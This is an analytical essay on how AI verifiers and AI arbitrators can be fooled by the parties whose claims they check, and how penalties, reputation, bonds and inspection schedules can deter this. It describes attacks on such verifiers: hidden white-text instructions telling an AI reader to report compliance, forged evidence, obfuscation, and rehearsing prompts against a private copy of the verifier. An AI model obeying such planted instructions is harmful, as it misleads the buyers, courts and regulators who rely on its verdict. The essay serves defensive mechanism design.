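# Can AI verifiers withstand strategic parties? Deterring false evidence, obfuscation and restricted access

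## What an AI verifier does and how it can be attacked

An AI verifier is an AI system that examines evidence and reports whether a claim is true. Human auditors, arbitrators and treaty inspectors have long done this work, and some institutions now give parts of it to language models. The claimant is the party whose claim is being checked, and it supplies or controls the evidence. The relying party is the one that acts on the verifier's report, such as a buyer, court, regulator or treaty partner. A claimant usually wants a favourable report whether or not it deserves one, so it may try to fool the verifier. The relying party therefore needs to know when honesty would serve the claimant better than deception.

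Suppose a supplier sells pressure valves to a manufacturer under a contract that requires it to pressure-test every batch before shipment and scrap any batch that fails. The buyer cannot watch the tests. The evidence is in the supplier's own files (test logs, engineers' emails, purchase orders and repair tickets), which also contain its prices, its other customers' names and details of its manufacturing process. The two firms therefore agree to have an AI auditor read the files, decide whether the supplier kept to the testing clause, and send the buyer only a verdict. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a similar auditor that runs inside a trusted execution environment (a sealed area of a processor that keeps data private and can prove which program ran on it) and has four possible verdicts: true, false, unsure and error.

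The narrow verdict protects the supplier's secrets, but it also prevents the buyer from seeing the evidence and judging it for itself, so a supplier that fools the auditor also fools the buyer.

A claimant can be a firm, a person who files an insurance claim, an AI agent that reports to its owner on its work, or a state that promises not to use civilian AI resources for military purposes. An essay in Lawfare suggests that preventing war might require credible evidence that states are keeping such promises. Claimants differ in how easily they can be punished. A court can fine a firm, but no court can reliably fine a great power, and fining a software agent has little effect unless whoever runs it has to pay.

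### Why cheap and confidential checking matters

Without the AI auditor, the buyer can trust the supplier, pay people to inspect the files, or turn down the deal. Suppose the deal would make the two firms $20,000 better off in total and a human audit costs $30,000. Then the audit is not worth buying, and if the buyer won't trust the supplier unchecked, a deal that would have helped both never happens. Confidentiality can also prevent the deal, even when the audit is cheap, because human auditors remember what they read. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how states could check one another's AI development, points out that the inspecting side can wipe an AI auditor's memory of confidential information, which it cannot do with a person. An AI auditor can also design new tests based on what it has found so far, while a fixed program runs only the tests written in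 advance.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) that people could make deals they can't make now if they could share information with a trusted intermediary and nobody else. Two of the sketches are directly relevant to the valve contract.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an arbitration system in which a standard contract clause sends disputes to a neutral AI adjudicator. The system collects documents, transaction logs and messages from the platforms the parties use. It interviews each side, takes further evidence, simulates a debate over any disputed facts, and gives a reasoned judgment. Money in escrow (deposited with a third party until the dispute ends) can then be transferred automatically. If the system finds evidence that is very likely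 fraudulent, or another attempt to manipulate it, it adds a small sanction to the judgment. Either party can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for human auditors, and can go to court as a last resort.

That sanction is the part of the sketch aimed most directly at cheating, but it is weak. Forethought does not specify the size of the fine, and a supplier that saves a lot of money by skipping tests may treat a small fine as a cost of business. The sanction also applies only when the system has found something that looks like fraud or manipulation. Forethought concedes that current systems cannot handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events, such as a pressure test.

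The sketch of confidential monitoring is closer to the valve case. Two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor reviews all of the first organisation's data and asks for anything that seems important and missing. It reports its conclusions to both sides and says how satisfied it is that it had good access to the data and that nobody tried to distort its findings. The auditor's operator then deletes the data. Forethought suggests supply-chain checks as one early use, though it rates this technology as harder than most of the others it describes.

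Unlike a fine, the statement about access lets a buyer act without proving that anyone meant to deceive. A buyer who learns that the supplier's records appear compliant but that the auditor never received the logs from one plant can discount the verdict, renegotiate or refuse to pay. However, an auditor can only report the gaps it notices. If no surviving document mentions a second set of repair tickets, the auditor has no sign that they are missing.

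### The AAA-ICDR AI arbitrator

An AI arbitrator already in service does part of this work. In arbitration, the parties agree to accept a neutral person's decision in place of a court's. The American Arbitration Association and its international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, opened the AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes without live testimony (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). They trained it on the association's past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. The association planned to extend it to other industries and larger claims, but *Can AI "illusions" invalidate an arbitration award?*, a lawyer's column in Globes from August 2026, still described the service as open only to construction disputes that need no testimony. According to Mondaq's *Arbitration Could AI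 Decide Your Next Dispute*, the association considers the tool unsuitable, at least for now, for cases that depend on live witnesses or complex facts.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure. Both sides must opt in, and the filing party pays $2,500. Each side in turn has ten business days to submit its arguments and exhibits. The AI summarises the submissions, the parties comment on the summaries, and the AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator, whom the AI selects from the association's roster, can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page.

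The protection a human arbitrator adds depends on how much of the file they read. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025), the association makes the arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the AI's errors. Yet its rules set no minimum amount of reading, and part of the service's appeal is that it saves time, though how much is unclear. (The association's own page claims 20–25% faster resolution, while the figures it gave for Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), a fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, are a cut of 40–50%.) An arbitrator who works mainly from the AI's summaries will probably catch a bizarre conclusion but may well miss an exhibit that the summaries left out.

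There are also legal reasons to keep a person in charge. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that it is questionable whether the US Federal Arbitration Act would support an award that no human had approved. A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration* reports that a court in Quebec annulled an award in 2026 because the arbitrator had based key parts of the reasoning on legal authorities that an AI system had invented.

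Unlike the valve auditor, the AI arbitrator receives evidence from two opposing parties. (In arbitration, "claimant" means the party that files the case, but here it means either side, since both make claims and supply evidence for them.) Under the American Arbitration Association rules, the AI and the human arbitrator consider only what the parties submit, and neither looks for missing records. This is tolerable because each party has every reason to expose a forged invoice or produce a letter that the other side left out. The valve supplier has no opponent, so the auditor has to notice if something is missing from the supplier's files.

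The same rules require the parties to behave honestly and refer them to separate standards of conduct. If a party breaches those standards, the association may stop administering the case or that party's related cases. The rules have no clause on inputs designed to manipulate the AI.

A related product could make it easier to test such manipulation in advance. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions and returns a simulated decision before any case begins. The association offers it for planning and settlement, but a party could also run the same evidence through it in several arrangements and use the one that gets the most favorable decision.

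### Overt and subtle attacks

An overt attack is plainly a violation once discovered. The valve supplier can commit one by falsifying evidence or by jailbreaking the verifier. Falsification means supplying forged or altered evidence, such as test certificates for batches the supplier never tested, or a failing pressure reading changed to a passing one. Jailbreaking means using inputs that make the verifier depart from its task. For example, the supplier might add white text on a white page, invisible to a human reader, that instructs any AI system reading the document to report full compliance. Courts have already encountered hidden instructions of this sort in legal filings.

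A subtle attack misleads the verifier without any statement that someone could prove false. The supplier can obfuscate by making true evidence hard to find or interpret through volume, complexity or presentation. For example, it might hand over 40,000 pages of genuine logs in which each plant numbers its batches differently and the three failed tests appear in the middle under an internal code. The supplier can also restrict access by withholding evidence, delaying it or narrowing what the auditor may examine. It might insist that repair tickets fall outside the agreed question, or deliver one plant's logs an hour before the report is due.

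Overt attacks differ from subtle ones in how much proof they leave. A certificate for a test on a day when the test rig was under repair contradicts the maintenance record for as long as both documents exist. White text stays in the file, and a supplier will struggle to give an innocent reason for it. Disorderly archives and late deliveries are harder to prove as manipulation because honest firms often produce them too. For example, plants that a company bought from different owners do number their batches differently. A penalty for messy records would also hit careless and overworked suppliers, and each of those cases would be a false alarm, a finding of manipulation against an honest claimant.

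Contracts can turn some subtle attacks into overt ones by requiring the claimant to make statements that someone can later check. If the supplier signs a statement that it has handed over every repair ticket, and a box of tickets turns up later, the withholding is now a provable lie.

Overt attacks can also be hard to punish. Detection probability, as used here, is the chance that an attack is discovered *and* attributed to the claimant, at once or later, and attribution can fail even when discovery succeeds. For example, the hidden instruction may have arrived in a subcontractor's invoice that the supplier merely passed along. Confidentiality makes punishment harder still. In Forethought's monitoring sketch, deleting the data protects the claimant's secrets, but it may also destroy the evidence the buyer would need to prove a forgery a year later, unless someone keeps a sealed copy.

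### When honest dealing is stable

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has exact terms for analyzing whether an attack benefits the attacker. A payoff is the value of an outcome to one party, including everything that party cares about, such as money, penalties and reputation. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can raise its own payoff by changing only its own strategy.

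Invented numbers show the difficulty in the valve case. Suppose the auditor misses every forgery and nobody pays a penalty. Each cell gives the supplier's payoff and then the buyer's.

| | Buyer relies on the verdict | Buyer walks away |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier tests the valves and reports honestly | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| Supplier skips the tests and forges certificates | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The supplier does better by forging whatever the buyer does (5 against 3, or 0 against −1). The buyer can work this out, so it walks away. The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both get nothing, although both would prefer the top left.

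From here on, a verification arrangement is called stable when no party gains by departing from honest conduct as long as the others are honest, which makes honest conduct by everyone a Nash equilibrium. In the table, that requires the 5 to fall to 3 or less. Suppose that better detection and a penalty reduce it to 2 and leave the other numbers unchanged. Honest testing and reliance are now an equilibrium, but so is the old outcome. A supplier that expects the buyer to walk away still has no reason to pay for tests, and a buyer that expects forgery still has no reason to stay. Stability therefore means that honest dealing can last once the parties expect it of each other, but it does not guarantee that they will come to expect it.

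A party uses a mixed strategy when it chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. For example, the auditor might closely examine one batch in ten, chosen at random so that the supplier cannot predict which. Commitment means binding oneself in advance to an action one might later prefer not to take. The buyer might commit to refusing payment whenever the verdict is "unsure", even though it will be tempted to pay if a production line is waiting for valves. This threat will affect the supplier's behavior only if the supplier believes the buyer is bound by it.

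Mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested parties will produce it. Rules are incentive compatible when each party does best by acting honestly. Designers can't always achieve this without giving up too much. Forethought notes that impossibility theorems have this implication for AI mediators in negotiations: a party can sometimes gain by misstating its position, unless the designers give up many deals that would have been good for everyone. But a mediator has to ask each side what it wants, which only that side knows, while the valve auditor is checking whether tests took place, and tests leave logs, repair tickets and scrapped valves. The designer of a verification scheme therefore has more evidence to use, provided that the supplier does not control all of it.

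## Theory: when penalties and reputation deter false evidence and jailbreaking

When a supplier doesn't control all the evidence, a forgery may be discovered, and the supplier has to weigh that risk against the gain. The standard account of this choice is *Crime and Punishment* by the economist Gary Becker (1968), which assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) is higher than that of any other use of the same time and resources. On this account, offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, and don't need unusual motives.

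Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). The offender earns Y, and with probability p a court convicts and imposes a punishment worth f. For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average amount of money, this equals Y − pf.

An attack on an AI verifier needs two small changes to the formula. The attack can fail, so the income Y becomes a gain G multiplied by the probability s that the attack fools the verifier. The punishment has two parts, a legal penalty L and a reputational loss R, and both arrive with detection probability d. The attack therefore pays when

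sG > d(L + R).

G is only the extra gain from the attack over honest dealing. The two probabilities need not add up to one, since a forgery can succeed today and be discovered next year. If the supplier must then return the money, the repayment is part of L.

Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of earning the valve supplier $1,000,000, for an expected gain of $600,000. To cancel that gain, L + R must reach $3,000,000 if the detection probability is 0.2, or $1,200,000 if it is 0.5. The small sanction in Forethought's arbitration sketch would probably fall far short of either sum.

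A more robust verifier reduces the penalty needed. If engineers harden it until the attack works only one time in ten, the expected gain drops to $100,000, and $500,000 in penalties is enough even at d = 0.2. Rehearsal increases the penalty needed, because a supplier with a private copy of the verifier can try hundreds of hidden instructions and submit only the best one. If that raises s to 0.9, the required penalty at d = 0.2 rises to $4,500,000. The rehearsals also leave no trace in the buyer's files.

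Delay also weakens a penalty. If a party values a sum due in one year at 95% of the same sum today (a discount factor of 0.95), it values a penalty ten years away at only about 60% of its face value. The $3,000,000 penalty would then have to be about $5,000,000 to have the same effect.

In the risk-neutral case only the product of d and L + R matters, so a buyer could halve the detection probability, double the penalty and deter just as well. Detection costs money, while a fine costs society almost nothing because someone else receives it. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk neutral, the cheapest policy is to convict very few of them and punish those few very heavily. He also noted that people with judicial experience tend to believe that certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment, and the estimates he cites, from US state data on seven felonies, suggest the same.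 In his model this can be true only if offenders like risk.

It is unclear how far those estimates apply to firms. The model also leaves out the possibility that the person in a firm who forges the certificate is not the one who pays the penalty. A plant manager who collects a bonus this year and expects to leave before anyone rereads the logs has little to fear from a fine on the company, however large.

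### Reputation and repeated dealing

R depends on how much business the supplier would lose. Suppose it earns $100,000 in profit from the buyer each period, has a discount factor of 0.95 per period, and would lose this trade forever if the buyer discovered an attack. The lost trade is worth

100,000 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 100,000 × 0.95 / 0.05 = $1,900,000.

At a detection probability of d = 0.2, the expected loss from exclusion is $380,000, less than the $600,000 the attack brings in, so exclusion alone does not deter the attack. At d = 0.5 the expected loss is $950,000, and exclusion suffices without a fine. The break-even detection probability is about 0.32. Below it, deterrence also requires a legal penalty, which at d = 0.2 must be $1,100,000.

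The result is sensitive to the discount factor. A supplier short of cash might have a discount factor of 0.8, and the same future trade would then be worth only $400,000 to it, too little to deter it even if discovery were certain.

Deterrence also depends on who hears about the attack. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) distinguishes repetition, where people behave well because the same partner will remember, from reputation, where strangers also hear and react. If ten equally valuable customers would all leave, R is $19,000,000 and exclusion deters easily at d = 0.2. But a confidential auditor tells only one buyer, so a contract that lets the buyer announce a proven forgery without revealing the supplier's data would greatly strengthen deterrence.

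All of this assumes the supplier keeps the same name. Friedman and Resnick model a large online community whose members meet in random pairs each period. Two members who cooperate get 1 each. A member who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Some members leave each period and newcomers replace them. If nobody can change names, members can sustain cooperation by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous period.

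If members can change names freely, this arrangement fails, because a cheat can return in the next period as a newcomer. Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues". Established members exploit them some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they have built a good record, which they then have reason to protect. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than this one. If a tenth of the members leave each period, the community loses about 5% of the value of full cooperation to these dues, and honest newcomers bear most of the loss.

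A valve supplier can't change its name as easily as a member of an internet forum can, but its owners can close the company and register another one. If the new company wins back the lost trade after four periods without orders, R is only about $352,000.

| If the attack comes to light, the supplier | R | Expected loss at d = 0.2 | Expected loss at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| loses this trade forever | $1,900,000 | $380,000 | $950,000 |
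| returns under a new name after four periods | $352,000 | $70,000 | $176,000 |
| has no further trade to lose | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Only the $950,000 in the first row exceeds the expected gain of $600,000.

An entry fee for each new name would raise the cost of starting again. However, Friedman and Resnick point out that even the best compromise on the fee may shut out some honest people who are poor while failing to deter the richest cheats. They prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each participant at most one in a given community, and uses cryptography so that it can't tell which identifier belongs to whom. People can still join under an ordinary name, but others have reason to distrust them for not taking the permanent identifier. For companies and AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the people who own or run them, since those people can always set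 up another company or agent.

The last row of the table applies to a claimant's last deal. A supplier that is about to close has no future trade to protect, so only L can deter it from attacking. If both sides know which deal is the last, the problem spreads to earlier deals. The buyer expects an attack in the final deal and refuses to rely on the verdict, so the supplier has no future trade to protect in the deal before it either, and so on back to the first. Friedman and Resnick avoid this by assuming that nobody knows in advance when they will leave. They also cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which a trader can sell its name when it leaves, which gives it a reason to protect the name's reputation. A supplier whose owners plan to sell the business has the same reason, because a damaged reputation would lower the sale price, provided that the forgery would come to light before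 the sale.

### Why penalties suit overt attacks, and where they fail

Because an overt attack leaves lasting proof, an auditor with a better model can catch it years later if someone has kept a sealed copy of the files. Suppose the first auditor has a 20% chance of noticing a forgery and two later re-examinations have a 25% chance each. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%, which is enough for exclusion alone to deter the supplier in the example. (Discounting takes some of this back, since the later discoveries count for less.)

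Overt attacks also tend to show intent, so a court or arbitrator can impose a heavy penalty with less fear of ruining a firm that was merely careless.

Penalties deter less when it is unclear who planted the hidden instruction, for example when it may have been a subcontractor or a rival. A contract can make the supplier responsible for everything it submits, whoever wrote it. This raises d and gives the supplier a reason to screen incoming documents, but it also punishes some suppliers who were victims of the attack.

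A penalty also deters only up to the amount the claimant can pay. If the supplier has $500,000 in assets, a $3,000,000 fine can take only $500,000, so its expected cost at d = 0.2 is $100,000. This is the main flaw in combining rare detection with enormous fines, because the fines soon exceed what most offenders own.

Sometimes the gain from cheating is too large for any penalty to outweigh. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument rests on the assumption that the first state to build one would gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. If that is right, a state that secretly broke a treaty against such projects could gain more than it would lose from any fine or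 trade embargo, and afterwards nobody might be able to impose one.

Early discovery could still deter such a state, because rivals could interfere with the project before it was finished. In the formula, this lowers s rather than raising L. The gain may also be smaller than it looks. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would risk war between great powers, loss of control over the system, and an extreme concentration of power inside the winning state. They conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. If so, a verifier is useful mainly for reassuring each state that the others are holding back. But the government that most needs deterring is one that thinks those dangers are exaggerated, and it would not share this preference for restraint.

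### Bonds

A bond is money that the claimant deposits in advance and forfeits if someone proves an attack. It works even if the claimant couldn't pay a penalty later, and it works in a last deal because it does not depend on future trade. The bond must make up any shortfall in L + R. At d = 0.2, a supplier with $1,900,000 of future trade at stake and no other penalty needs a bond of $1,100,000. A new supplier, or one on its last deal, needs the full $3,000,000.

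Bonds this large can drive away honest suppliers. At a discount factor of 0.95, locking up $3,000,000 for one period costs the supplier $150,000, more than its entire profit of $100,000. At d = 0.5, the full bond falls to $1,200,000 and costs $60,000 a period, which leaves the deal profitable. An escrow account that pays interest would reduce the cost, but a small firm may still be unable to raise the money for the bond. Better detection is therefore worth more to honest suppliers than the deterrence formula alone implies, because it reduces the bond they must post.

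Someone must also decide when a claimant forfeits the bond. Friedman and Resnick mention bonds as an alternative to entry fees but note that bonds, unlike fees, require a central authority to judge misconduct. The buyer is a poor choice of judge, and it probably shouldn't receive the forfeited money either, because it would then profit from a false accusation.

In *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a committee checks disputed answers. Operators deposit a stake, run language models for clients, and publish an encrypted log of each request and answer. Anyone can challenge an answer within a fixed period. If someone does, committee members rerun the request inside trusted execution environments and compare the outputs byte by byte. The operator loses some or all of its stake unless two thirds of the committee reproduce its answer.

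This gives a very clean test of misconduct, but only under strong assumptions. The same request must produce exactly the same output every time, which requires fixed hardware and software. The logs must remain available, the sealed environments must stay secure, and honest verifiers must hold at least two thirds of the verifiers' own stake. More importantly for the valve contract, the test shows only that the operator ran the agreed model on the agreed input. If the supplier submits a forged certificate, every rerun will reproduce the same mistaken verdict. The stake therefore deters the firm running the auditor from tampering with it, but the buyer still needs a separate bond from the supplier.

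### False alarms

So far we have assumed that only guilty claimants are penalized. Now suppose that an AI verifier checks 10,000 claimants, 1% of whom attack it. It catches half of the attackers but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest claimants.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 50 |
| Honest claimants | 9,900 | 99 |
| Total | 10,000 | 149 |

Only 50 of the 149 flagged claimants are guilty, so a buyer that punished everyone flagged would punish about two honest suppliers for each dishonest one.

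Successful deterrence increases the share of flags that fall on honest claimants. If only 0.1% of claimants attack, the verifier catches five attackers and flags about 100 honest claimants, so fewer than one flag in twenty is correct.

False alarms also change the deterrence condition. If honest claimants face the same penalty with probability h, honesty lowers a claimant's risk of being penalized by only d − h, so an attack is profitable when sG > (d − h)(L + R). This hardly matters when h is 1%, but when d is 20% and h is 10%, the required penalty doubles from $3,000,000 to $6,000,000. Raising the penalty drives honest firms away. Even when h is 1%, a $3,000,000 penalty costs an honest supplier an average of $30,000 per check, almost a third of its profit in the example. The risk of wrongful exclusion also makes future trade less valuable. If an honest supplier has a 1% chance of losing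 the trade each period, R falls from $1,900,000 to about $1,600,000.

Becker said in a later lecture that the state should take the likelihood of punishing innocent people into account when choosing its policy. This is a strong reason to punish a claimant flagged by an AI verifier only after a second examination confirms the flag. Suppose the second examination confirms 90% of the guilty and clears 95% of the innocent. Then 45 guilty claimants and about five innocent ones are punished. The probability of detection falls only from 0.5 to 0.45, so the required penalty rises from $1,200,000 to about $1,330,000. The second examination must differ enough from the first, because the same model reading the same file will tend to repeat its mistakes, while an inspector who visits the test rig probably won't.

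A cheating supplier may still try to hide among the false alarms. If most flags are wrong, the buyer will learn to ignore them, and a supplier that keeps its forgeries close to the size of ordinary errors can always blame a faulty gauge. If the buyer follows up only a third of the correct flags, d falls from 0.5 to about 0.17 and the required penalty triples to $3,600,000.

This objection is serious, but a supplier that disguises cheating as error limits what it can gain. It can pass off changing a reading from 99 bar to 100 as a mistake, but not forging the certificates for a month of skipped tests. Repeated cheating is also easier to detect. Over 20 checks, an honest supplier with a 1% false-alarm rate has about one chance in a thousand of drawing three or more flags, while a supplier that attacks every time and faces a 50% detection rate is almost certain to. This calculation assumes that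 errors are independent, but a verifier that misreads an honest plant's unusual date format will flag that plant repeatedly.

The parties can reduce that problem by testing the verifier on honest files first, recording what triggers false alarms, and agreeing in advance which further records the supplier must produce after a flag. These steps do little against a single large attack by a supplier with a clean record and a plausible excuse. They also don't help when there is clear proof of an attack and the only doubt is who planted it.

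### When falsification is costly but still possible

The deterrence condition treats an attack as a yes-or-no choice, but a supplier can also choose how much to exaggerate. Navin Kartik studies this choice in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009). A sender knows a number, such as the pressure its valves can hold, and wants the receiver to believe it is higher. The cost of lying rises with the size of the lie, and may come from random audits and penalties, the work of fabricating figures, or a dislike of lying.

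In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates and the receiver corrects for it. Suppose buyers expect suppliers to overstate the pressure their valves hold by 5 bar. If a supplier whose valves hold 120 bar reports 120, buyers will infer 115, so it reports 125 and bears the cost of lying. Honest reporting is therefore not stable, even though buyers end up with roughly the right beliefs.

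Heavier penalties reduce exaggeration but don't eliminate it. In a typical version of the model, the penalty grows with the square of the lie's size, so a small exaggeration brings almost no penalty but still improves the buyer's opinion of the supplier. A fixed minimum fine for any misstatement might deter small exaggerations, but it would also fall on honest suppliers whose gauges are slightly inaccurate. Buyers also lose information at the top of the scale. Because reports can't exceed the maximum, the best suppliers all report the highest values and buyers can't tell them apart, however heavy the penalty.

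In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study how to design a pass-or-fail test when the party taking it can secretly falsify the input. One of their examples is the car makers that fitted "defeat devices", software that lowered a vehicle's emissions only during testing. The falsification costs in their model include expected fines and reputational damage.

The valve example illustrates their solution. Suppose the contract requires valves to hold 100 bar, a pass is worth $1,000,000 to the supplier, and each bar of overstatement costs it $50,000 in effort and expected penalties. No supplier will pay for more than 20 bar of overstatement, so the buyer can pass every adequate valve and fail the rest by setting the pass mark at 120 bar. A supplier whose valves hold 110 bar spends $500,000 on falsification and passes. One whose valves hold 99 bar would have to spend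 $1,050,000, so it gives up.

Even suppliers with adequate valves have to falsify to pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and show that the best tests in their model require it. The buyer gets the right answer, but a rule that forces good suppliers to lie would be hard to defend in a contract that also punishes forgery. Still, a modest safety margin in the pass mark uses some of the same logic.

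The method also weakens as falsification gets cheaper. If each bar of overstatement costs $25,000, the pass mark needs to be 140. If the test scale stops at 130, a supplier with 99-bar valves can reach the top for $775,000 and still come out ahead. To remove that incentive, the designer has to approve an honest report of 99 bar with a probability of 22.5%. When falsification is cheaper still, the best test must also reject some good valves at random. When falsification is free, the buyer learns nothing from any test of this kind.

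A higher pass mark helps only if bigger lies take more effort or bring larger penalties. Bigger lies plausibly take more effort when someone has to rig a physical test, but typing 130 into a log is no harder than typing 101, so there the penalty has to grow with the discrepancy. Jailbreaking fits the model even less well, because the same line of hidden white text can turn either a small failure or a disastrous one into a pass.

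Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a receiver that can observe how much falsification took place. The designer can then make a good result count for less as falsification rises, which reduces the reward for cheating. This helps most when falsification costs little, and when it costs nothing, only this approach gives the receiver useful information. A line of white text costs almost nothing to add, so the buyer's money is better spent on finding the text than on raising the pass mark.

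## Theory: how often to check, and why the checker must also gain

The buyer has to check for hidden text or forged certificates to find them, and checking costs money. The deterrence condition took the detection probability as given, but in practice it depends on how often the buyer checks. A buyer that expects to find nothing will check less, and the supplier is more likely to cheat when it expects few checks. The inspection game is the standard model of this problem.

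### The inspection game

In the simplest version, the supplier either complies with the contract or violates it, and the buyer either checks or doesn't. An unchecked violation earns the supplier G and costs the buyer b. A check costs the buyer c and always catches a violation. Catching one saves the buyer the loss b, cancels the supplier's gain and exposes the supplier to a penalty L. Each cell gives the supplier's payoff and then the buyer's, relative to a deal in which the supplier complies and the buyer doesn't check.

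| | Buyer checks | Buyer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier complies | 0, −c | 0, 0 |
| Supplier violates | −L, −c | G, −b |

As long as c is smaller than b, the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, because under any pair of fixed choices one side would gain by switching. If the supplier always complies, the buyer saves money by not checking. If the buyer never checks, the supplier violates. If the supplier always violates, the buyer always checks, and then the supplier prefers to comply.

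A party will randomise only if both of its options are worth the same to it. Suppose the buyer checks with probability q. A violation then earns the supplier (1 − q)G − qL on average, and complying earns nothing. The two are equal when

q = G / (G + L).

Now suppose the supplier violates with probability p. The buyer loses pb on average if it doesn't check and c if it does, so it is indifferent when

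p = c / b.

If G = 100, L = 300, c = 5 and b = 100, all in thousands of dollars, the buyer checks 25% of shipments and the supplier violates the contract in 5% of them.

### The paradox of penalties

If the contract raises the penalty from 300 to 900, the buyer checks only 10% of shipments, but the supplier still violates the contract in 5% of shipments. L does not appear in the formula for p.

Just after the penalty increases, the buyer is still checking a quarter of shipments, so a violation would cost the supplier 150 on average and the supplier stops cheating. The buyer's checks now find nothing, so the buyer cuts back to save money. Once it checks less than 10% of shipments, cheating becomes profitable again. The buyer makes fewer checks than before the increase, but more violations escape notice (4.5% of shipments, up from 3.75%). These two effects cancel, so the buyer still loses 5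 per shipment on average.

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, modelled crime as a game of this kind between criminals and the police. His result contradicts Becker's because Becker assumed a fixed chance of conviction, whereas Tsebelis's police respond to the crime rate. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game with more detailed payoffs based on empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) takes an evolutionary approach. The laboratory experiments covered later test whether real people play the mixed equilibrium. But the paradox can arise without exact equilibrium play, as long as the checker cuts back when it stops finding violations, which is a common way to run an audit budget.

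Cheaper checks do reduce violations. If an AI auditor cuts c from 5 to 0.5, the violation rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. The buyer still checks 10% of shipments, because that rate depends only on G and L, but now finds a check worthwhile even when violations are rare. The supplier therefore can't cheat as often without provoking more checks.

An AI check may also miss violations that a human auditor would catch. If it catches only a share a of violations, the violation rate becomes c / (ab). A check that costs 0.5 and catches half of all violations gives a rate of 1%, which is still much lower than the rate with a perfect check that costs 5. But when a is below G / (G + L), the supplier gains by cheating even if the buyer checks every shipment. That threshold is 25% with a penalty of 300 and 10% with a penalty of 900, so a less accurate verifier can deter the supplier if the penalty is heavier.

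### Committing to a checking rate

The paradox disappears if the buyer can commit to a checking rate before the supplier decides whether to comply. Suppose the buyer commits to checking 26% of shipments when the penalty is 300. A violation now earns the supplier 74 − 78 = −4 on average, so it complies every time. The buyer's average cost drops from 5 per shipment to 1.3. If the penalty is 900, committing to check 11% is enough and costs 0.55 per shipment. Heavier penalties are useful again because the buyer no longer responds to good behaviour by checking less.

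In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) use "leadership" to mean that the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. The supplier should know how often the buyer will check shipments, but not which ones.

Once the supplier complies, each check wastes the buyer's money. A buyer that promised to check 26% of shipments would save 5 each time it quietly skipped a check. It can make the promise credible by paying for the year's audits in advance and showing the supplier the receipt, or by letting a public lottery pick the shipments. A buyer with many suppliers also has a reputation to protect, because the suppliers can compare how often it checks. If the auditor is an AI, a trusted execution environment could prove to the supplier that the program inside it selects shipments at the promised rate and examines each one selected. Cheaper checks also help, because at a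 cost of 0.5 the buyer has little reason to skip them.

Reputation may be the weakest of these methods. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2008) studies one long-lived police officer facing many short-sighted potential offenders and finds that an officer who thinks ahead might tolerate more violations than one who doesn't.

How the checker is paid also matters. Andreozzi's *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (2004) reaches the conclusion in its title for a game in which the inspector moves first. This could happen in the valve example if the buyer hired an outside auditor, paid it 50 for each violation it caught, and let it choose the checking rate. At 26% the supplier complies, so the auditor pays for its checks and earns nothing. At 24% the supplier always cheats, and the auditor earns 0.24 × (50 − 5) = 10.8 per shipment. The auditor therefore earns more by checking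 too rarely to deter cheating, so the buyer should set the rate itself.

A buyer may also have too few auditors to check everything. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Stackelberg security games in such cases. In these games, a defender with limited inspections commits to a probability of inspecting each target, and an attacker observes these probabilities before choosing a target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have all used these games to plan patrols.

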